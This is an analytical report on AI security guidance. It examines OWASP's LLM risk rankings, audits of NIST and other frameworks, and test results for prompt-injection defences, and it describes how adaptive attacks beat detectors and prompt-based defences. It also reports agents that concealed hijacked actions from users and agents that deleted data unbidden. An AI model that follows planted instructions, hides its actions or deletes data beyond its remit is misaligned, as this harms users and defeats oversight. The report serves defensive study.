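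These statements don't rule out the possibility that defenses keep the count low. Attackers may regularly fool the model but gain nothing because the software around it limits what they can do. That would show that limits on access work, but it would be little evidence of whether teams can stop injections from reaching or influencing a model. A developer who concludes from the low count that input filters work could spend money on the wrong defense.

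At least three other explanations fit the same count.

Vulnerability databases record prompt injection poorly. They miss many flaws in hosted services, and they have no natural place for models' tendency to follow planted instructions, which no product update fixes. Ordinary bugs in AI software are much easier to record. As more of them are added, other categories grow and prompt injection falls further down the ranking, even if the number of injections stays the same.

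A separate public dataset shows how this can happen. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* contains 7,725 entries and, according to its PyPI page, collects vulnerability records by searching for 56 keywords related to AI. This search will return many conventional flaws in software that happens to run a model. The dataset also has an entry for every test in garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses, so some of its "incidents" are types of test and need not have happened to anyone. The dataset may or may not share records with OWASP's corpus, but it is a good reason to check what any large incident count includes.

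Another explanation is that databases and classifiers file injections under their consequences. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, began with instructions in an email and ended with a possible leak of company data, so it fits equally well under prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. A classifier that can assign only one label may choose disclosure, the entry just below prompt injection, because the report emphasises the leak. The case is then not counted as prompt injection.

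Allowing only one label per record could have a large effect on the counts. Kumar and colleagues assigned categories from OWASP's agentic list to 451 registry records, and 350 of those records received more than one. The records have 964 labels in total, so keeping one for each record would remove 513 labels, or 53%. The accounts of OWASP's method don't specify whether its classifiers could assign more than one label.

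Finally, attackers may have easier options. Stealing a password or poisoning a popular software package can give them direct control, while an injected instruction works only if the model reads and follows it. The planted web instructions that Chen and colleagues tested rarely worked, and many of those that Google found resembled pranks. Criminals may see little reason to invest in injection yet. If so, the low count is accurate for now but doesn't reliably predict how common these attacks will become.

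Incident counts are probably low partly because incidents are poorly recorded and partly because they are filed by consequence. Both follow from how the databases work, though how much each contributes is unknown. Effective defenses may also keep the counts low, but Invicti goes too far when it concludes that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working."

### What blocked attempts could settle

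The four explanations predict different things, so better data could separate them.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most injections | Many capable attempts, most of them stopped by a control that someone can identify, and more harm in applications without that control |
| Databases don't record injections | Losses in the private files of insurers and incident-response firms, with no matching public record |
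| Databases file injections under their consequences | A higher count when people reread the existing records and look for the original cause |
| Attackers prefer easier routes | Few capable attempts, even against poorly protected applications |

Rereading the records is the easiest of these tests because it needs no new data. Two people could independently read a few hundred of OWASP's 6,639 sorted records, mark every cause they find, and see how much more often prompt injection appears.

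Testing the defense effect requires logs from working applications. For each attempt, the logs must record whether the instruction reached the model, whether the model followed it, which control stopped the resulting action, and how much harm the action would have done. Suppose that 1,000 payment assistants with a control and 1,000 without it face similar attempts for a year. If two of the protected assistants and 60 of the others send money to a thief, much of the difference is due to the control. If the numbers are two and three, the attacks were weak and the control had little effect.

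Comparing companies that use a security control with companies that don't could mislead, because companies with more to lose tend to buy more protection and attract more attackers. A vendor could avoid this problem by assigning the control to customers at random. For customers without it, the vendor could record what the control would have blocked and hold suspicious actions until a person reviewed them, so that nobody would lose money because of the experiment.

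The closest thing to such logs is Perplexity's collection of pages that its browser agent's classifier flagged. The collection shows that a deployed defence flags many pages, but not how many of those pages would have harmed a user if the classifier had missed them. Supporting OWASP's explanation would require that number.

### Why misinformation rose

The disagreement is reversed for misinformation, which voters put near the bottom even though it was near the top by incident count. Invicti describes this as the widest gap on the list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's definition covers wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent.

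Invicti's explanation is that many practitioners still think of misinformation as a chatbot user believing a false answer. In 2026, a model's answer can also start a tool call. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time.

The Agent Incident Registry offers partial support. In 82 of its records, an agent caused or nearly caused harm without any attacker, and 77 of these involved actual harm. Some of these agents ran destructive commands or published things nobody had asked them to publish. However, the registry also has 36 records of the older problem of people trusting and acting on a wrong answer from an AI system, and 31 of these involved harm. Selective publication inflates the share of harmful records in both groups.

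Many of the agent accidents could also go under a different heading. If an agent deletes a database because it wrongly believes the database is empty, a reviewer who cares about the cause might classify the accident as misinformation. One who cares about the remedy might classify it as excessive agency, since removing the agent's permission to delete would have prevented the loss whatever the agent believed.

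The mix of databases may explain much of the gap. A wrong answer is rarely a vulnerability in the usual sense, so vulnerability databases should contain few cases of misinformation. Databases of AI harm contain many more because they include incidents whatever their cause. ReversingLabs doesn't say which AI harm database OWASP used, but the AI Incident Database gives an idea of what such databases contain. MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify the incidents in that database, labels only about half of them as intentionally caused.

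Adding one database can move a category from negligible to prominent in the ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5,000 of OWASP's sorted records came from vulnerability databases and 1% of them involved misinformation, while the remaining 1,639 came from the harm database and 40% of them did. That would make 50 misinformation cases from the first source and 656 from the second, or 10.6% of all the records. Without the harm database, the share would be 1%.

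The classifiers may have counted cases as misinformation that don't fit OWASP's definition, such as fake voices and videos. OWASP's entry is about applications that mislead the people relying on them, whereas a fraudster makes a deepfake false on purpose. OWASP's own round-up of exploits for the second quarter of 2025 included a deepfake voice scam against banks. Ranking the risks separately for the vulnerability records and the harm records would show how much of misinformation's rise depends on the harm records.

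The harm is still real, and including the harm database was a good decision. A collection built only from vulnerability records would have missed most accidents, which cause much of the documented harm. But it is doubtful that the gap between the vote and the data proves practitioners underestimate the risk. If voters took "security risk" to mean something an attacker can exploit, they would not have counted accidents, which the database includes.

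Whether misinformation belongs on a security list depends on what the list is for. A developer needs to prevent wrong payments, and the letting agency could lose money if its assistant misreads an invoice or accepts a forged one. Some protections, such as a limit on the size of a payment, apply whether the wrong figure came from a criminal or from the model.

Accidents and attacks still need different tests. Accidents happen at the rate the model makes mistakes, which a developer can estimate from ordinary use. An attacker looks for one input that makes the model fail, then repeats it. OWASP's advice to base answers on authoritative sources helps against accidental errors, but it fails when an attacker has altered the source. Testing only for attacks, in turn, misses accidents. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a widely used test with 1,054 cases, and found that every case begins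 with an attacker's instruction.

Misinformation belongs on a list for developers, since they have to deal with the consequences whatever the cause. Analysts should count it separately from attacks. Otherwise an increase in mistakes will look like an increase in attacks, and a company may respond by buying attack filters, which don't prevent mistakes.

### Crosswalks and complete coverage

OWASP's ranking exercise could show that the voters were wrong, and in two places it did. Crosswalks are an easier test to pass, because each incident only has to fit somewhere on a list.

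Kumar and colleagues used the agentic Top 10 for theirs. Its ten entries are:

- Goal hijacking
- Tool misuse
- Abuse of identity and privileges
- Supply chain vulnerabilities
- Unexpected code execution
- Poisoned memory and context
- Insecure communication between agents
- Cascading failures
- Exploitation of human trust
- Rogue agents

The team set aside 36 of the 487 registry records as outside the list's scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in machines without generative AI. Each of the other 451 records matched at least one entry on the list, and they matched 2.14 entries on average.

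The team's rules for selecting events made a perfect score likely. The registry includes only events that involve a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, and OWASP's entries describe the same mechanisms. An event without such a mechanism would have been excluded, so it couldn't have counted against the list.

Full coverage is also easier to reach when records have several labels each. With ten entries and 2.14 labels per record, an average entry applies to 21.4% of records. If someone assigned labels at random at that rate, the chance that a record would match no entry is 0.786^10, or 9%, so random labelling would cover about 91% of the records. Kumar and colleagues didn't label at random, and their labels are useful for finding similar cases. But the list's 100% coverage is only about nine percentage points above what random labelling would achieve, which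 makes it much less striking than it would be against a baseline of zero.

The labels were not independent judgments either. Automatic rules alone labelled 175 of the 451 records, another 271 kept at least one label that a curator had assigned earlier, and five have a manual override. The team writes that "coverage is not independent validation" and warns against using the labels to estimate how common each category is.

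The registry's website is less careful. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) tells standards bodies that a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" becomes "a query, not an opinion". But the result of that query would depend on how broadly the rules define goal hijacking. It would also depend on who publishes, a caveat the same page gives for its counts in general.

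### OWASP's exploit round-ups

OWASP maps recent incidents to its own lists in periodic round-ups, which it describes as selections rather than exhaustive reports. The round-up for the second quarter of 2026 has six cases. The one for the first quarter has eight, according to the news site Claw Times, and OWASP mapped each of them to both the LLM list and the agentic list.

The eight cases include an agent built with OpenClaw that deleted the contents of a user's inbox, a supply chain breach that affected AI laboratories, and the exploitation of a code-execution flaw in Flowise, a tool for building LLM applications. Claw Times's summary presents only one case, GrafanaGhost, as a prompt injection, and there it describes a way to extract data but names no victim. The small number of prompt injections fits the idea that attackers have easier routes, but eight hand-picked cases can't establish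 it.

The round-ups are good teaching material, because a developer can follow a case from cause to consequences and then look up the relevant advice. They work less well as a test of the lists, because the organisation that writes the lists also chooses the cases and assigns the labels, so an incident that fits no category is unlikely to appear. Claw Times calls the first-quarter report a "comprehensive" taxonomy and a compliance reference, which claims far more for the report than OWASP does.

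Combining the round-ups also requires care because eight of the ten code numbers on the LLM list changed meaning between editions. LLM06 means excessive agency in the first-quarter report, which uses the 2025 numbers, but unbounded consumption in the third-quarter report, which uses the 2026 numbers. A company that counts its incidents by code could easily record an agent with too many permissions as a cloud-cost problem. According to Invicti, the new edition maps its entries to fixed versions of nine other frameworks, which reduces this risk for those frameworks.

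A match between an attack and a list does not show that following the list would have prevented the attack. In the first case in the first-quarter round-up, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to find and exploit weaknesses in Mexican government agencies, and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP mapped the case to excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse. Those labels fit loosely, since an AI system did harmful things with tools and private data got out. But the attackers were the ones using the AI system. Nothing in Claw Times's account suggests that the agencies were running an LLM application, and if they weren't, following the whole LLM Top 10 would not have made them safer.

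Broad categories make such matches inevitable. A list with the single entry "an AI system contributes to harm" would cover every incident of realized harm in every database. The broader an entry is, the more incidents it covers and the less it helps developers prevent them.

A more demanding comparison would match each incident to individual recommendations instead of categories. Reviewers would identify the recommendation that should have prevented the incident, find out whether the victim had followed it, and judge whether it would have worked. This is possible for at most 97 of the registry's 487 records, because the sources for the other 390 don't show how any control performed.

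## Whether the advice is specific enough to follow and check

Reviewers can match an incident to a single recommendation only if they can tell whether the victim had followed it, which depends largely on how the recommendation is worded.

### A line-by-line audit of three AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audited three documents that organisations use as guidance on AI: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, the EU's ALTAI self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, and a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Five researchers read the documents independently and logged every passage that could weaken security if an organisation implemented it exactly as written.

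They found 136 of these "concerns": 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The team gave each concern one of four root causes:

- Under-defined process (60 concerns): the text omits instructions that a secure implementation needs.
- Ambiguous specification (33): readers could reasonably interpret the wording in different ways.
- Data vulnerability (31): the passage could lead to a leak of sensitive data.
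- Unenforceable control (12): nobody could enforce the measure as written.

The examples of vague advice are convincing. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to "regular tracking" without giving a frequency. The ICO toolkit recommends "appropriate" technical measures against bias. A company could claim that almost anything it did, however little, followed such advice.

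The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.84 for the ICO toolkit, 0.88 for NIST and 0.90 for ALTAI, so the researchers mostly flagged the same passages. This makes the audit repeatable, but the concerns could still be wrong, because people who work from the same instructions can make the same mistake.

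Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious. Madhavan and colleagues kept a concern if at least three of the experts accepted it, and excluded 12 that did not meet this threshold. For ten of those, all from NIST and ALTAI, the experts thought specialists could safely apply the advice as written. Whether advice is too vague therefore depends partly on who reads it.

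### How the audit calculates its scores

The team turned its judgments into numbers with these formulas:

- Risk score of a concern = probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4)
- Root-cause score = total risk score of the concerns with that cause ÷ total risk score of all concerns
- Compliance-security gap = number of concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ number of all concerns × 100

An invented framework with four concerns shows how they work. The rating in the last column follows the team's rules for combining probability and severity.

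| Concern | Root cause | Probability | Severity | Risk score | High or above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the job of reading the logs | Under-defined process | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Incident reports have no set format | Under-defined process | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Staff must retest the model "regularly" | Ambiguous specification | 3 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Backups may stay unencrypted | Data vulnerability | 2 | 4 | 8 | Yes |

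Under-defined processes account for 16 of the 30 total risk points, so their root-cause score is 0.53. Data vulnerabilities score 0.27 and ambiguous specifications 0.20. Two of the four concerns are rated high, which makes the compliance-security gap 50%.

### What the 69% figure means

The audit's best-known result is that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks". The "identified risks" are flaws that the auditors found in NIST's text, and the percentage is the share of those flaws that they considered serious. All of the flaws are unaddressed by definition, since the auditors would not have logged them otherwise. The figure therefore does not mean that a company that follows the framework would remain exposed to more than two-thirds of the risks of AI.

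The measure can also improve when a framework gets worse. If the invented framework gained four trivial ambiguities, its gap would fall from 50% to 25%, because two of eight concerns would rate high instead of two of four.

The published percentages don't match the published counts either. The table below applies the formula to the ratings that the team gives in its discussion of each framework. (A summary table in the paper swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI.)

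| Framework | Concerns | High or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

The paper's discussion gives another figure for NIST, 56.41%. Madhavan and colleagues left 69.23% in the abstract when they revised the paper in July 2025. By the printed counts, the ICO toolkit still has the largest gap, but the three frameworks are within three percentage points of each other.

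Two other headline numbers are weak evidence about security. The abstract presents an average root-cause score of 0.25 for NIST and the ICO as a sign of weak implementation guidance, and 0.33 for ALTAI as a sign of under-defined processes. But each framework's root-cause scores add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of root-cause categories in which it has concerns. NIST and the ICO toolkit have concerns in four categories, and ALTAI in three. Any other framework with concerns in four categories would also score 0.25, however good or bad its guidance.

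ALTAI scores worst on the "attack vector" index, at 0.51. The index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score and sums the results. If every concern had the same risk score, the index would be 0.51 for ALTAI, 0.30 for the ICO toolkit and 0.29 for NIST, which are exactly the published values. The index therefore mainly measures how concentrated the concerns are. ALTAI scores worst because 19 of its 28 concerns share a category, which has no obvious connection to how easily anyone could attack a system.

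Even with correct arithmetic, the audit would have three limits as a test of security advice:

- None of the documents is a security standard. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's rights and that ALTAI promotes trustworthy AI. They wanted to know what happens when companies rely on such documents for security anyway, which is a fair question because some companies do. But a lack of technical detail in a toolkit about rights isn't a failure by its publisher.
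- The auditors chose the probability and severity of each concern themselves. A concern with a probability of 4 counts as high if its severity is 2 ("minor system damage") but not if it is 1 ("minor system impairment"). Reasonable people could easily disagree about which applies.
- No data on attacks entered the scores. The paper illustrates its concerns with real incidents, including the 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at the internet company Cloudflare. Both happened years before NIST published its framework, so neither can show what following it would have changed.

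The audit is most useful as an annotated list of vague passages that NIST and the other publishers could revise. Its percentages are a poor basis for ranking frameworks or estimating how much protection they give.

### An earlier audit of mandatory standards

The method comes from *Compliance Cautions* (2020), in which Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues assumed perfect compliance with three US standards and looked for the security problems that would remain. The standards cover the protection of tax records, card payments and the electricity grid. Organisations have to comply with them, often under threat of fines, so reading them literally is fairer than it would be for a voluntary framework.

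Researchers found 148 problems. Four compliance experts reviewed 49 of them, confirming 36, judging 10 plausible elsewhere and rejecting three. Two of the experts worked for New York City's cyber defence agency and could look for the problems on a city network. The expert review is firmer evidence than severity ratings alone, but it still concerns weaknesses rather than attacks.

The tax standard shares a problem with the AI frameworks. It requires a review of access policies every three years or after any "significant change", but it does not specify what counts as significant or who should do the review. Stevens and colleagues point out that a recruiter with no security training would qualify as the reviewer.

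Some specific rules also caused problems. The tax standard requires organisations to check that data has been erased from every third piece of electronic media. An auditor can easily verify compliance, but an organisation could comply by checking its small memory sticks and skipping its largest drives. The standard also requires staff to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write new passwords down near their desks. Organisations might have made a better decision about password changes without the standard.

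### When a reader can act on advice

Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot (2022), in *Security Best Practices*, distinguish an outcome, such as having strong passwords, from an action, such as enforcing a minimum length of eight characters. They define advice as actionable if it involves "a known, unambiguous sequence of steps" that its intended readers understand how to carry out. Advice that cryptographers can follow may therefore be useless to the developer of a shopping assistant.

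They applied this definition to 1,013 pieces of advice on securing internet-connected devices such as cameras and door locks. The advice came from 69 documents by 49 organisations, and 68% of it was not actionable. They also examined the UK government's code of practice for such devices. Of its 13 guidelines, which the government describes as "practical steps", only the rule against default passwords was actionable. The guideline to "communicate securely", for example, calls for manufacturers to manage all encryption keys securely but gives no method for doing so.

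The 68% is a warning about security advice in general, and AI checklists may be better or worse. The classification also takes judgment. *A Close Look at a Systematic Method for Analyzing Sets of Security Advice* (2022), by the same researchers, compares a second person's classification of the 1,013 items with the original and proposes changes to the method. Actionable advice is also not necessarily good, and the password-expiry rule would count as actionable. *Systematic Analysis and Comparison of Security Advice as Datasets* (2022), which applies the method to the UK guidelines and a related European standard, notes that it sorts advice by type without judging technical quality.

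Advice can be specific enough to follow but hard to check, or the reverse. Barrera and colleagues give the example of adding at least 32 random bits to a password before scrambling it for storage. A developer can do this in a line of code, but an outsider who sees only the scrambled result can't tell whether the developer did. By contrast, a rule that a device must hold none of its previous owner's personal data doesn't say how to remove the data, but a tester can check whether the memory is empty.

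### One risk across four kinds of guidance

Resource abuse, which OWASP calls "unbounded consumption", is a good case for comparing AI checklists because spending limits are far easier to specify than protection against manipulation. Providers of large models usually charge by the token, so an attacker can harm a business by running up its bill without taking its service offline.

The table below compares OWASP's risk list, a NIST profile, a Chinese government baseline and a vendor framework from Cisco on who must act, what counts as done and whether an outsider could check. The rows on NIST and China rely on *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations.

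| Guidance | What it offers on resource abuse | Who must act | What counts as done | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | Advice to cap requests from a single source | The application's developer | A cap that works, at a level the developer chooses | Yes, by exceeding the cap |
| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | Does not list the risk | Nobody | Nothing | No |
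| China's basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) | Rules on the security of training data and models; Zhou and colleagues cite none on runaway costs | Nobody, for this risk | Nothing, for this risk | No |
| Cisco's AI security framework (2025) | "Compute quotas", as an example of a safeguard | Left open | Left open, with no figure | Only once somebody defines the quota |

OWASP's advice is the only entry here that a developer could follow and a reviewer could test. Chang and colleagues at Cisco mention quotas in a list of areas where they plan to publish best practices, so it would be unfair to treat the phrase as finished advice. Still, a developer who had only that document would learn little more than that quotas exist.

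A request cap can pass every check and still fail to stop an attack. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called OverThink, in which an attacker plants decoy problems in content that a model will retrieve. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, spends a lot of effort on the decoys and then gives the user the same answer it would have given without them. The attack slowed models by up to 18 times on one set of questions and up to 46 times on another.

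The attacker in that case sends no requests. Suppose a shop allows each customer 60 questions an hour, and a planted decoy makes every answer use 20 times as many tokens. The shop's bill for those answers could rise 20-fold while every customer stays within the limit. An auditor who tested the limit would find it working. The shop also needs a limit on the cost of each answer.

Research has largely neglected resource abuse, although Zhou and colleagues found that OWASP's 2025 list, MITRE ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy all name it. The researchers also classified 120 research papers on the security of hosted models. Only five dealt with availability or cost, and none of the 50 defences in the collection targeted resource abuse.

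Developers can still defend themselves with rate limits, timeouts and budgets, which researchers seldom write papers about because they are ordinary engineering. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) match OWASP's entry to two long-recognised software weaknesses, uncontrolled resource consumption and excessive iteration. The collection contains no tested defence against newer attacks such as OverThink, and no measurement of how well the ordinary limits work against them.

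A checklist entry that answered all three questions could be quite short:

> The application's owner sets a maximum cost for each task and for each customer per day. The application stops any task that reaches either limit and alerts a named person. To check this, a reviewer uses a test copy of the application to run a task that exceeds each limit.

This wording works for any model and price list, and it would also cap the bill if someone used a customer's stolen key. However, a limit that is too low interrupts legitimate work, and an attacker might deliberately use up a customer's daily allowance. The owner would have to adjust the limits after seeing normal use. A reviewer could still check in an hour whether the limits exist and work.

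### The case for general wording

Defenders of general advice argue that it outlasts particular products and suits many kinds of organisation. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, call NIST's AI framework "intentionally non-prescriptive". That is sensible, because a bank and a letting agency could hardly use the same spending limit, and a rule written around one model's settings might be obsolete within months. Chang and colleagues similarly catalogue attackers' techniques but not the detailed procedures, which they say change too fast to be worth listing.

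The password-expiry rule supports this argument. It was specific, auditors could check it, and organisations had to keep following it after security experts had stopped recommending it. A general instruction to protect accounts with current methods would have stayed useful for longer.

General wording also works well when readers can fill in the gaps. Stevens and colleagues raised one concern that the tax standard left the names of taxpayers' relatives unprotected. New York's experts rejected it because their agency always encrypts whole tax records, though the standard did not require this. But the agency had eight people working only on compliance, and a small company that follows the same standard may have nobody who would think to encrypt the whole record.

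The argument is much weaker when outsiders rely on the document. *NISTs Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) explains that a 2018 Ohio law protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. If a framework leaves most decisions to the company, a court may struggle to decide whether the company implemented it. NIST insists that nobody should use such frameworks as audit checklists, yet all four experts in the study by Stevens and colleagues had seen auditors go through compliance documents line by line. *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026) finds the same weakness, a lack of testable controls, in two documents that companies use to demonstrate responsible AI: NIST's AI framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

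Advice can be both lasting and checkable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for standards that are measurable and that organisations can apply consistently in very different settings. The spending limit above meets both requirements because it specifies the person responsible, the result and the test but leaves the number open. Barrera and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to keep the main advice general and link to detailed instructions that are updated separately. This works only if the link leads to real steps and somebody maintains them.

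Neither solution helps when nobody knows how to achieve the recommended result. Barrera and colleagues argue that a recommendation to achieve an outcome isn't a practice if the way to achieve it is still an open research problem. A developer can cap spending today, but no developer can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every planted instruction, however precisely the recommendation is worded.

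## Advice on preventing prompt injection, compared with tests and incidents

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, so the usual advice is meant to make injections less likely to work. In its 2025 list, OWASP told developers to set firm limits in the system prompt, separate and label outside content, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Vendors also offer injection detectors and models trained to resist injections. Published success rates for all of these defenses vary widely, mostly because researchers test them in different ways.

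### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, researchers send an application a set list of known attacks and count how many work. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows or learns how the defence behaves and revises the attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences adaptively, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the 12 defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

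The table below shows how seven of the defences performed on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do office tasks while reading content that may contain planted instructions. Every test used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark, and the adaptive attack is an automated search that could try up to 800 versions in each case.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
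|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

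Fixed tests can make a useless defence look perfect. GPT-5 Mini, another model in the study, resisted the fixed attack every time, both with each of these defences and with none, so a vendor could have tested a broken filter on it and truthfully reported that no attacks succeeded. The adaptive search beat the unprotected model in 75% of cases.

### Firm instructions and marked text

The easiest advice to follow is to tell the model what it must never do and to mark outside content so that the model treats it as information rather than instructions. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are based on the assumption that an injection works by diverting the model from the user's request, so they make the request or the trusted text more prominent.

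On Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither made much difference. Many successful injections presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so a model that focuses more on the user's request is no safer against them. Ye and colleagues found that models go by the style of a text more than by its label, which is another reason to expect little from labels.

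Nasr and colleagues conclude that these prompting defences add no robustness, which is slightly too strong. With GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, a large gap for a test of 80 cases. The researchers expect that an attacker with a bigger budget would close the gap. They may be right, but spotlighting would still help a developer whose attackers have small budgets. The third prompting defence in the study, a system prompt that its inventors had optimised automatically against jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time.

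In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested similar advice on a different problem. They put three invented secrets, such as a database access ID, into a chatbot's system prompt and set an automated attacker to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round and used the replies to plan the next ten. It stopped after 500 rounds or once it reached a severity score of at least 0.9 out of 1, with each complete secret worth 0.3.

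| Defence | Round in which the attacker reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Explicit ranking of system instructions above user input | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |

None of these defences had failed completely in an earlier test of 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, so a team that stopped there would have missed the worst results. The failures were also hard to predict, because scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round.

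The table's ranking of the defences is less reliable than the overall pattern. It appears to rest on one long campaign per defence, and because breakthroughs came so suddenly, a second campaign could easily produce a different order. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off. The company behind the study, Swept AI, sells tools for verifying AI systems, and the paper recommends them.

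Firm instructions and markers take almost no effort to add and hardly affected how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed, so there is little reason to leave them out. But it is a mistake to rely on them to protect anything valuable. An auditor who finds a rule against revealing passwords in a system prompt learns that the developer thought of the problem, and that the model may have access to passwords.

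### Input filters and detectors

An input filter blocks text that matches known attack phrases. A detector, usually a small model trained on harmless text and known injections, classifies each new text before the main model processes it. Checklists recommend this kind of screening in very general terms. In its checklist, the research organisation RAND advises operators to "continuously monitor for unusual inputs or outputs" that indicate security problems, and maps this item to prompt injection. The item doesn't define what counts as unusual or specify what should happen next.

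The four detectors in the table fail in two ways. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and limited the adaptive search to a 71% success rate, the best result of the group, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks, down from 74%. PromptGuard left the agent almost as useful as before but stopped very few attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that all the detectors substantially harmed usefulness, but their figures for PromptGuard don't support this.

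The trade-off is hard to avoid because a good injection looks like ordinary business correspondence. Many of the successful texts in the study read like routine workplace notes. In the letting agency's case, a fraudster and a plumber who has changed banks could both send the same sentence announcing new bank details. A detector that sees only the email can't distinguish the two, so it has to block both or pass both.

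False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads a million web pages and eight contain planted instructions, roughly the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web. A detector that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags one harmless page in a thousand would catch about seven of the eight and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

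The detector MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent still takes the same action, the action probably came from something it read. On the Llama 3.3 70B model, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without information about the defence and in 95% with full information. Another detector, Data Sentinel, checks whether a text distracts a second model from a simple dummy task. The original paper reported that it missed almost no attacks, but in the retest the attacks got past it every time.

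The adaptive tests were harsh in one respect, because the search received the detector's confidence score after every try, which a stranger sending an email would not. This matters less for an openly published detector, because the attacker can run a copy and send only a version that passes. It matters more for a private detector that reveals nothing and blocks senders after a few failures. The search needed a median of 46 tries to find its first success against PIGuard, compared with 13 against the unprotected model, so an attacker who gets only three tries may never succeed.

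### Models trained to resist

Training a model to resist prompt injection usually means showing it many injections and rewarding it for ignoring them. Application developers rarely train their own models, so for them this advice amounts to choosing a model that is already resistant.

Three of the 12 retested defences train the model on a known set of attacks, and the resistance did not carry over to new ones. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. A similar method called StruQ and a jailbreak defence called Circuit Breakers both failed in every case tried. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where models gained lasting resistance only when the attacks were generated during training.

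The large commercial models do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The scenarios covered office tools, programming and control of a computer screen. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user in its final reply. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%.

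| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

These are the extremes and three models in between. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had low rates. General ability, measured by a test of graduate-level science questions, correlated only weakly with resistance, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The developer and the training method seemed to matter more.

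Counting only concealed attacks as successes makes the models look safer than they are in some uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the attack in about half of those, which gives the 8.5% figure. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the action in 1–3% of attempts. A visible warning afterwards has some value when a document is stolen but may come too late for a bank transfer, so a developer of payment software should look at the rates for all harmful actions, concealed or not.

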